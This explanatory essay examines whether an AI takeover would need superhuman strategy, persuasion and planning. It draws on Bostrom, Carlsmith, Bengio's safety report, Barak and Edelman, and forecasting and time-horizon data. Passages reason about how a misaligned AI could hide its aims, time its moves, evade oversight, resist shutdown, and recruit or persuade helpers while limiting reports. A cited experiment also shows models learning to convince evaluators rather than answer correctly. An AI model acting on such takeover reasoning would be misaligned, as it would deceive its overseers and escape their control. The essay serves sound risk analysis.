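# Whether AI takeover requires superhuman strategy, persuasion and planning

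## What takeover means and which skills can be checked automatically

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future against its will. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about losing control of machines long before anyone could build one that posed the problem. The worry has returned with the AI systems of the 2020s, whose abilities are growing fast and very unevenly. They improve fastest at work that a computer can grade, such as writing code, proving theorems and finding flaws in software, and more slowly at strategy, persuasion and long-term planning, where success takes years to show or remains a matter of opinion. So it matters whether an AI would need superhuman strategy, persuasion and planning to take power, or whether the skills that improve fastest would be enough, given enough copies running at high speed.

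*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), describes takeover as the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the term "loss of control", meaning that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It focuses on systems that actively undermine control and sets aside the passive case, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control withers. Under both descriptions the loss must last, but it need not involve human extinction or a single all-powerful machine. A cyberattack that closed a country's banks for a month would be a disaster, but not a takeover if people then got their banks back.

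An AI would also need a motive to take over. A *misaligned AI* pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and developers can create one by accident. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This error was harmless in a game, but Carlsmith worries that a capable planner with almost any unintended goal would have reason to gather power, because power helps with nearly any project. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but passive, a power-seeking system would resist efforts to undo the damage.

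Experts disagree widely about how likely AI takeover is. Bengio and colleagues name three factors behind such a scenario: the capabilities to carry it out, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. The dispute over strategy is about capabilities, so following it means assuming the other two factors for the sake of argument.

### How a verifier trains a model

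A *verifier* is a fast, reliable way to tell whether an attempt at a task succeeded, using few resources. A test suite, which runs a program on many inputs and checks the outputs against the correct ones, is a verifier for code. A proof checker, which confirms every step of a formal argument, is a verifier for mathematics. Verifiers matter because they are used in reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent AI progress in both fields.

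A model receives a problem, such as a function to write, and produces many attempts. The verifier scores each one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats. The model can surpass the best human examples because nobody has to know how to write the function, as long as tests can show whether it works.

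The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that a system can practise a task if someone can reset the environment after each attempt, run many attempts, and reward each one automatically. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five conditions that make a task well suited to training: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

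Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than producing it, as with a sudoku, and sometimes far harder. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet does a population any good. A decision's *horizon* is the gap, in time or steps, between the decision and the result by which people judge it. A long horizon hurts training because fewer attempts fit into a year and more outside events affect each result. Preparation can make checking easier. For example, reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but once someone has written good tests, the check takes moments.

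An unreliable grader does more damage than a slow one, because training with it can improve the wrong skill. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but did not make the answers right more often.

Wei sums this up as the "verifier's law", the claim that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The evidence is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Wei notes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them, but also that a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular. The benchmark record therefore shows that AI quickly learns tasks that are easy to check, but much less about how slowly it learns other tasks. Karpathy writes that for tasks that are hard to check, developers have to rely on imitation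 of human examples or hope that skill learned elsewhere carries over.

A *verifiable domain* is a field in which a verifier can grade most attempts. In an *unverifiable domain*, such as grand strategy, judging success is slow, costly, noisy or open to dispute. Most fields fall somewhere between the two.

### Jaggedness

Because training works much better on some tasks than on others, AI is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that seem no harder to people. Researchers call this *jaggedness*. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner describes a small shop that the AI company Anthropic let an earlier version of its model Claude run. Claude managed to choose stock, set prices and deal with customers, but it hesitated over an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost.

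Toner puts ease of verification first among the causes of jaggedness, and contrasts mathematics and code with business strategy, where nobody has a good way to tell what will still look wise in several years. Toner also lists whether someone can paste all the relevant context into the model's input, how hard adversaries are working to make the system fail, and whether the job has a physical side. A takeover would be harder on all three counts, since it would involve opponents, physical things and a lot of context that nobody has written down. Some people expect jaggedness to fade, for instance once AI can do AI research and fix its own weak spots. Toner thinks it may last, but does not say they are wrong.

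Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. For each task, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The jaggedness index caps each value at a limit such as 3 in either direction, then takes the standard deviation across all tasks. A model that is equally good or bad at everything therefore scores zero. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the human average on the same two tasks, and the index fell to 0.91.

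By that measure, the newer model is smoother. But the example has only two tasks, both with answer keys, so it doesn't show how the models compare on tasks without a verifier. The paper also suggests that training on verifiable rewards may increase jaggedness. The cut-off hides the size of the tallest spikes, since a model just past the limit and one far beyond it get the same value. The example also compares the models with people working without tools, whereas people resisting a takeover would have many. The term *superhuman*, which means better than the best humans at a task, is of little use without the size of the advantage and the tools the humans had.

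### Six skills for taking power

Which skills would an AI want? The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known answer in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "cognitive superpowers":

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
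- social manipulation, for winning support and getting people to act as it wants
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure and for escaping control
- technology research, for building weapons and means of surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest.

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. A program that beats every chess grandmaster is superhuman in the ordinary sense, but a hacking superpower would have to outmatch all the world's security teams and intelligence agencies together, with their software. Bostrom allowed that an AI might start with only some of the six superpowers, since a system strong at AI research might build the social skills it lacked. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the summary quotes, doubted the underlying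 premise that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compared the machine's relation to us with that of a man to a mouse, and Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison.

The table below sorts the six by how quickly, easily and reliably someone could judge success. The placements are rough judgements loosely based on Wei's five tests, and a reader could reasonably place one or two of the six a step higher or lower.

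| Skill | How fast | How cheaply | How reliably | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Seconds for whether an exploit works; weeks or more for whether an intrusion stays hidden | Very cheap on a copy of the target software; dearer on live networks | High for the break-in, lower for stealth | Mostly verifiable |
| Intelligence amplification | Minutes or hours for faster code and small experiments; months for a large training run | Cheap when small, very expensive when large | High for speed and test scores; disputed for the choice of research direction | Mixed |
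| Technology research | Seconds for a proof; months or years for a physical device | Cheap on a computer, costly in a laboratory | High where an instrument gives a number, lower under field conditions | Mixed |
| Economic productivity | At once for a sale or a trade; years for the health of a company | Cheap in simulation; real losses in a real market | Money is a clear score, but luck moves it too | Mixed |
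| Social manipulation | Minutes for a reply or a stated opinion; months or years for loyalty | Cheap per message; costly when the target has to take real risks | Fair for opinions, poor for lasting action | Mixed, mostly hard to verify |
| Strategizing | Minutes in a game; years in politics or war | Cheap in a game; a real crisis allows no second attempt | Poor, because luck and rivals' choices blur the result | Mostly unverifiable |

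Most rows in the table mix things a computer can check with things it can't, and to some degree so do the two at the ends. An AI can practise strategy in a game. Carlsmith notes that AlphaStar, which plays the war game StarCraft, carries out complex and flexible strategies over long matches. A computer can confirm that an AI broke into a server, but it cannot so easily grade whether attacking that server that week was worth the risk of alerting its owners. Much of what is slow to judge in the other five skills is itself strategy, so it is hard to say what an AI with those five of Bostrom's skills but without strategy would look like.

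### How many skills, and how good

Bostrom's list doesn't specify how many of the six skills a takeover would require. Under Carlsmith's definition, a system has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best people at *some set* of tasks that bring real power in today's world to whoever does them very well. His examples are much like Bostrom's and include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war and politics. The definition doesn't require the set to include strategy, so a group of systems that was superhuman at hacking and engineering but middling at politics could qualify.

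Two further conditions do require planning, but at a lower level. The system must make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, which Carlsmith calls agentic planning. It must also have strategic awareness, which means its model is good enough to predict what gaining and keeping power would lead to. Loosely, it should be able to answer questions like what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people turning it off, "about as well as humans can". AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. Understanding what power is useful for is also much easier than knowing how to gain it, since most adults could answer Carlsmith's two questions sensibly but very few could organise a coup.

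Carlsmith's definition errs on the side of including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening. Carlsmith does not claim that systems meeting these conditions could take over, and doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient. A footnote offers a stricter threshold for readers who want more precision: machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. That would include strategy, but Carlsmith thinks the danger could arise without it.

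Bengio and colleagues start from what a system would need to get out from under human control, and tabulate seven capabilities:

- agentic capabilities, meaning autonomous action and planning towards short-term and long-term goals in spite of obstacles
- deception
- theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and want
- situational awareness, the use of information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is undergoing a test
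- oversight evasion
- persuasion
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to create or maintain copies and variants of itself.

Bengio and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive and report that experts disagree on exactly what combination or level of capabilities a system would need. Their list and Bostrom's both include persuasion. The newer list leaves out technology research and economic productivity, puts strategy under agentic capabilities, and mentions hacking only in the surrounding discussion. The lists differ probably partly because evading a developer's monitoring is a different task from prevailing over all of humanity. The table does not require superhuman ability, but Bengio and colleagues do insist that a system would have to combine several capabilities, in sequence and over long periods in the real world. In February 2026, they judged that existing systems could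 not do this.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from people picturing different *routes*, or ways a takeover could happen, each with its own required skills. A *weakest-link skill* is one without which a route fails, however strong the other skills are. Persuasion might be the weakest link in a route that depends on a president's trust, but hardly matter in one that depends on hijacked weapons. Showing that AI lacks a skill therefore rules out only the routes that need it.

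### Three claims about strategy

Arguments about takeover often run together three claims of very different strength:

- Takeover needs some strategy.
- Takeover needs strategy as good as that of skilled humans.
- Takeover needs superhuman strategy.

An AI that revealed its aims before it could win would probably lose, so a takeover plausibly requires some sense of timing, but not necessarily better timing than a good general's. The most natural argument that it requires superhuman strategy is the size of the opposition. Humanity has many skilled strategists, who start with control of the armies, power stations and off switches, so an AI that was only as skilled as they are would seem unlikely to win. However, there could also be many AIs, and the writer Holden Karnofsky has argued that human-level systems could win by numbers.

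Forecasts about AI in unverifiable domains divide in a similar way. Under the *human-level ceiling* hypothesis, AI reaches the level of skilled humans in these domains and stays there. Under the stronger *shortfall* hypothesis, it stays clearly below that level. People who say that AI "will never be good at strategy" may mean either, and the two have different consequences.

| If takeover needs | a human-level ceiling | a shortfall |
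|---|---|---|
| superhuman strategy | prevents it | prevents it |
| strategy as good as skilled humans' | does not prevent it | prevents it |
| some strategy | does not prevent it | prevents it only if the shortfall is very deep |

The entries hold only if nothing makes up for the missing skill, such as human allies who supply the plan. They cover only the quality of strategic judgement. A system whose judgement never exceeds human level could still think much faster than a person and run as many copies. One could draw the same table for persuasion, where AI might stop at a different level.

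A system that learns strategy mainly from human examples has no obvious way to get far beyond them, which gives some reason to expect a ceiling near human level. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that models still fall short of people, at least for now and in one field. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between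 performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, and report that leading AI agents wrote research papers for them, which expert reviewers rejected.

These tests measure research judgement, so they are only a rough guide to political or military strategy. Whether AI can learn to plan over long horizons at all is also disputed. Both hypotheses are about the level at which AI stops improving, and results from one point in time cannot settle that, because a system on its way to superhuman strategy would first be worse at it than people.

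## Long-term strategy and planning

An AI that could break into any computer would still have to decide which ones to attack, and when. Many people think such decisions would determine whether a takeover succeeded. The AI would have to choose targets whose loss people could not repair. Emptying every bank account, for example, would reveal the AI but gain it nothing if a few soldiers could still disable its data centres. It would also have to wait until it could win, but act before its developers replaced it. It would have to hide what it was doing while it waited, and adapt once people fought back.

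In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that the real world offers little reward for the kind of strategy seen in chess. Chess provides the usual picture of a superhuman strategist, a program that may give up its queen for reasons that nobody watching understands until much later in the game. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, software engineering and parts of science, but they think it would gain least in long-term planning.

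### How far ahead anyone can see

Barak and Edelman sort work by how soon someone can judge it. Designing a bridge counts as short-term work, even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A company's ten-year plan is long-term work because it can't be tested this way. Taking over the world would be an extreme case of long-term work, and might involve founding many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries, and secretly building laboratories. Barak and Edelman grant, for the sake of argument, that AI will learn to make and carry out plans lasting years. They doubt that it would be much better at this than people, who would have AI engineers and advisers of their own.

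Barak and Edelman's first reason is that predictions become less accurate the further ahead they look. Over a few days, weather forecasters with large computer models easily beat simple rules. Over longer periods, their advantage shrinks until the models do no better than the historical average for the time of year. Barak and Edelman expect much the same of economies and politics, where outcomes depend on many people's decisions.

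A little arithmetic shows how harsh this can be. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every *d* days, starts at size *e*, and ruins the forecast once it reaches size *E*, then the forecaster can see ahead for

T = d × log₂(E / e) days.

If forecast errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only about twenty days. Barak and Edelman claim only that many real systems become unpredictable at some finite time ahead, not that societies are chaotic in this strict sense. Beyond that point, even a more intelligent forecaster lacks the information to predict what will happen.

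Vanessa Kosoy, who researches AI alignment, replied that this misapplies chaos theory. A chaotic system's starting point eventually stops mattering if the system stays within bounds, as the weather does. Whatever happens today, next July will probably be about as warm as most Julys. Wealth and technology have kept accumulating for a very long time rather than fluctuating around an average, and they are nowhere near their physical limits, so an early lead could still matter decades later.

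Barak answered that a fairly simple rule captures the predictable part of the future about as well as a complicated one. The rest, Barak argued, is chaotic and over the long run amounts to noise, which disrupts complicated rules more than simple ones. Kosoy found this argument suspect without a more rigorous statement. Kosoy added that fast and slow processes affect one another, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what needs to happen soon.

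Kosoy seems right that planning can help without detailed prediction. Someone who can't predict next year's share prices can still get richer by saving. But saving is also a simple rule, which is Barak's point. An AI would not need superhuman foresight to decide to gather money and computing power because they are likely to be useful.

### Do the best leaders have the best minds?

Barak and Edelman's second piece of evidence comes from people whose job is to plan. The figures below come from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues of Swedish men who took cognitive tests when they entered the army.

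| Occupation | Test score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
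| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |

Doctors outscored even the heads of the largest companies, who earned three times as much. About one man in five scored above 0.85. Barak and Edelman expect AI's main advantage to be processing large amounts of information quickly, an ability such tests roughly measure. They argue that if this ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

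Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with Barak and Edelman that AI will probably be best suited to short, well-defined decisions, but thought the argument from executives' test scores was the weakest part of their case. He argued that companies do not always hire the executives who would perform best, and that good executives rely heavily on experience. Different mental abilities also correlate only modestly, so the people who are best at running companies will seldom be the very best at a particular test. If anything, Christiano took executives' high pay, above-average scores and ability to move between companies as signs that mental ability matters. The table gives this view some support, since executives' scores rise with firm size.

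Kosoy thought the argument ignored business acumen, charisma and military genius. Barak replied that a leader's success depends on fitting the circumstances. Barak's examples were Steve Jobs, who made Apple enormously successful but failed with another computer company, NeXT, and Abraham Lincoln, who might have handled the Cold War badly. Kosoy objected that a mathematician can also prove one brilliant theorem and get nowhere with the next, which doesn't show that mathematical talent is a myth.

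The Swedish figures are evidence against the idea that boards and voters pick leaders for raw cleverness. They are much weaker evidence about an AI with strategic ability far outside the human range, because all of these groups are within one standard deviation of each other.

### Learning from distant rewards

Even if superb strategy paid well, an AI might have no way to learn it. Reinforcement learning needs some attempts to score better than others. Suppose that a system gets its reward only after *H* steps, and that at each step it has a chance *p* of making a mistake that ruins the whole attempt. The chance of reaching the reward is then

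(1 − p)^H.

If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts reach a reward 100 steps away, but only about 0.004% reach one 1,000 steps away. In the second case, the system would need about 23,000 attempts, on average, to succeed once. That is feasible if each attempt takes a minute on a computer, but not if it takes a year of politics. Barak and Edelman note that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, had two advantages here. The rules allow only a limited number of moves, and the program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which nobody can do in an election.

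But the formula is just as sensitive to *p* as to *H*. If the chance of a ruinous mistake at each step falls to 0.1%, 37% of attempts get through 1,000 steps. A system that gets better at avoiding such mistakes can therefore handle longer plans without having trained on them. Developers can also reward progress along the way, such as a company's revenue each quarter, but the system then learns to raise quarterly revenue whether or not that is good for the company. In real life, people also notice many of their mistakes and recover from them, though an AI whose takeover attempt was discovered early might not be able to recover.

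Barak and Edelman conclude that developers will train powerful systems mainly on short-term objectives, even if the systems later make decisions with distant effects. They do not expect experience on the job to make up for this, because it supplies too little data. By their estimate, an average worker reads the equivalent of about two million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, whereas training a large model takes roughly a trillion. In support of their conclusion, they also wrote that reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings. It has since succeeded in code and mathematics, but work in those fields can be graded quickly, so their concern about distant rewards remains.

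Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, draws a similar conclusion from evolution. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.) Natural selection improved human judgement about survival over hundreds of thousands of years, but it put little pressure on people to become good engineers, since one person could invent the spear and everybody else could copy it. AI developers, by contrast, can test a machine's engineering quickly but would have to wait years to find out whether its strategic decisions were wise.

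Seth Herd objected in a comment on the post that people learn most of their wisdom from accounts of how others succeeded or failed, and that an AI can read those too. Lee replied that people pass on surprising stories and ones that confirm their beliefs, and that drawing the right lesson from them takes some judgement. Lee concedes that an AI with mediocre instincts might still make superhuman decisions by thinking for longer and with less ego.

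### If strategy gains little, lacking it costs little

Barak and Edelman mean to be reassuring when they argue that a brilliant strategist does only slightly better than a competent one. But if they are right, an AI that is merely competent loses little by not being brilliant, and people cannot count on being better strategists to protect them. The contest would depend on other things, such as who had more computing power or control of the more important machines. Barak and Edelman do not rely on human strategic superiority, but on people having short-term AI systems of their own.

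This argument applies only to high levels of skill. Extra skill can be nearly worthless above a certain level and still matter a great deal below it. For example, nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next March much better than by using past averages, but someone who didn't know the averages would do far worse. So if Barak and Edelman are right, a human-level limit on AI's strategic ability would do little to prevent a takeover, but a limit below human level might still do a lot, depending on how far below it was.

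Lee thinks that even a severe weakness in strategy might not prevent an AI from taking over. An AI that could engineer self-replicating machines might take over with no more strategic ability than a chatbot. Or a strategically weak AI might build a second AI that was much better at strategy, and be too unwise to give it the right goals. Lee does expect weak strategy to make an AI easier to control with methods that don't depend on it having good goals. The scenario with self-replicating machines depends entirely on a technology that nobody has built, so it shows little more than that takeover without strategy is conceivable.

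### Forecasting contests

Strategic skill in war is hard to measure because nobody can run the many wars needed to compare AIs. Forecasting is easier to study because each forecast can eventually be checked against what happened. It is also part of strategy, since anyone choosing between two plans has to predict how each would turn out.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams and had simple software. They reasoned that forecasts have some irreducible error because events depend partly on chance, and they believed that the best human forecasters were already close to that limit.

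The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very fast, agreed that such a limit exists but saw no reason for it to be at the human level. In 1980, the group argued, people might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", members of the public who did considerably better, and later teams of superforecasters did better still. The group conceded that Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen their example well and that there might not be much room left for improvement.

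Most of these contests use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

ForecastBench, a running contest organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from records such as share prices and conflict statistics, while "market" questions come from forecasting sites and are more often about one-off events. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model. It mentioned a recent disagreement about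 how long this would last, with the statistician Nate Silver saying ten to fifteen years and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two. The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the lead at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

AI systems likely matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, lists several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. For the best system, made by the company Cassi AI, a test for a difference in accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data were quite compatible with equal skill. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median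 on market questions.

A large caveat is that the human forecasts date from 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts scores for difficulty, but acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, had already listed further problems that spring in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. The superforecasters had to answer many questions in a hurry and did not work in teams, and the questions with known answers were mostly short-term. Some models also copied the market forecasts included in their instructions. GPT-4.5, for example, gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions. In April 2026, Good Judgment estimated that the best AI's error on market questions was still about 50% larger than the superforecasters', at 0.059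 against 0.039.

A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), compared ForecastBench's entrants with market prices. By August the contest had tested 527 forecasters, and after a correction for the number of tests, none had clearly beaten the price it was given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a limit that neither people nor machines can exceed by much, although some forecasters might have a small advantage that would take more questions to detect.

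Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a fairer match in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where a negative number means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant human win? |
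|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time. The professionals still did better as individuals, and four of the ten beat every bot.

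So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still barely held at the start of December 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, counts it among predictions that events have falsified or soon will. "Falsified" is premature, because bots have matched trained people but not meaningfully outperformed them. But bots were far behind when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, and had roughly caught up a year later. In July 2026, the writer Scott Alexander suggested in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that another year would give a good idea of whether AI had stalled at the human level or passed it, and that two years should settle the matter.

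If AI forecasting stalls at the human level because nobody can predict elections any better, people could not use superior foresight against AI either. They could still do so if the cause were a shortage of training data.

### What forecasting leaves out

In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, considers AI's judgement generally worse than people's but argues that judgement matters less in forecasting than it seemed. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, while an AI can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville used to doubt that language models were suited to forecasting, because they did not seem good at producing new insights on their own, but changed position now that models solve important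 open problems in mathematics. De Neufville still finds that the bots are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make. If de Neufville is right, an AI planning a takeover could presumably make up for mediocre intuition, at least partly, by doing a great deal of dull work quickly.

Planning also depends on causal questions, because a planner needs to know what an action would change. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) separates ordinary forecasts ("will this party win?") from conditional ones ("if it wins, will the stock market crash?") and causal ones ("would its victory cause a crash?"). A conditional forecast can be right even when there is no causal link. For example, voters may throw out a government because the economy is already failing, which makes a recession more likely after a change of government even though the change didn't cause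 it.

AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasting questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. Experts who spoke to Alexander in late 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. Causal questions are harder to grade, because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows.

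Planning against opponents is harder than forecasting an election, because opponents would change their actions to thwart the plan. AI has done well at poker and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, but those games have a clear winner and take hours rather than years.

### Carrying out long tasks

An AI also has to carry out its plan. METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It records how long each task takes skilled people, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In March 2025, METR estimated that the best public model had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. Newsroom America reports that this horizon doubles every four months, which would multiply it by eight in a year.

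A model's time horizon measures the length of the tasks it can complete, judged by how long they would take a person. This can be confused with the delay between a decision and its result. A programming task may take a person two days to complete, but a computer can grade it in ten seconds. A long time horizon shows that a model can keep a large job on track, which most takeover plans would require, but not that it can choose well when nobody will know the result for years.

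METR built its original tasks around research and software engineering, and it acknowledged in January that relatively few of them were still too hard for the newest models, which makes long time horizons difficult to estimate (METR, 2026). Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as difficult for AI as tasks that take them thirty, but difficulty climbed steadily beyond thirty minutes. A tenfold increase in time horizon is therefore much easier from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

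An AI that expected people to shut it down after one failed attempt would also care more about which tasks it could complete 99% of the time than which it could complete half the time. Under the simple model used above, with the same risk of a ruinous mistake at every step, an AI that completes half of all 24-hour tasks would have a 99% success rate only on tasks that take about 21 minutes or less. Real success rates may not follow this curve.

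Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks, and models do worse at it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's results with what OpenAI and Google reported about the use of AI in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences in how each organisation picks and times its tasks may explain part of the gap, but they would have to be large to explain a factor of 33. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

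### Running a business

Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They expect the AI executive to have little or no advantage. If its strategy were like a deep chess combination, the AI executive could not briefly explain why the plan was good, and they doubt a sensible board would trust it blindly.

Experiments so far have involved smaller businesses. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, had language models run a simulated vending machine. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, and a single run could take more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the better models, made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that went wrong, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered.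 Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and the point at which a model's memory filled up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

The models are old by now, so their profits are weak evidence about current systems, but how they failed is more interesting. The individual decisions were easy, but the models made small errors, didn't notice them, and built on them. The real shop that Claude ran at Anthropic also lost money through simple oversights. A takeover plan that went wrong in this way would fail early, without an expert strategist having to defeat it, but such mistakes tend to become rarer as models improve.

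AI has apparently done much better in a business where results come quickly. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The AI did not need better judgement than the best human forecasters, because such a system can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need hours to find and analyse one. The founder said the AI could not repeat this over the next seven months, because it had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems had started competing for the rest.

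## Persuasion and manipulation

An AI with a good plan and plenty of money would still need people. Data centres need technicians, power stations need operators, and someone has to sign contracts and unlock doors. Until robots can do this work, an AI that lost all human cooperation would eventually stop running. Persuasion could help an AI recruit helpers, secure physical labour, keep its opponents divided, and win authority to make decisions on people's behalf.

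### How persuasive would an AI have to be?

Persuaders can succeed without being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, which is the ability that people who worry about AI persuasion often imagine. A gifted politician wins over millions of people while leaving millions more unmoved. Most people turn down an ordinary salesperson, who then tries the next one.

Physical labour needs the least persuasion. An electrician can wire a data centre for the wages, without believing in the project or knowing who is behind it. Salesmanship is probably also enough to keep opponents divided, because people already disagree about AI and much else. An AI could give each side more reasons for what it already believed.

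How persuasive an AI must be to gain authority depends on who holds that authority. If thousands of companies and government offices could hand decisions to the AI, it would need to persuade only some of them, and a politician's skill might be more than enough. But if the plan depends on one suspicious general, the AI has no one else to try, so it would need something close to reliable control over that person.

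Recruiting people for secret or illegal work raises a different problem, which is that everyone who refuses can report the offer. Suppose an AI needs *n* helpers, a fraction *a* of the people it approaches agree, and a fraction *r* of the others report it. The expected number of reports is

n × r × (1 − a) / a.

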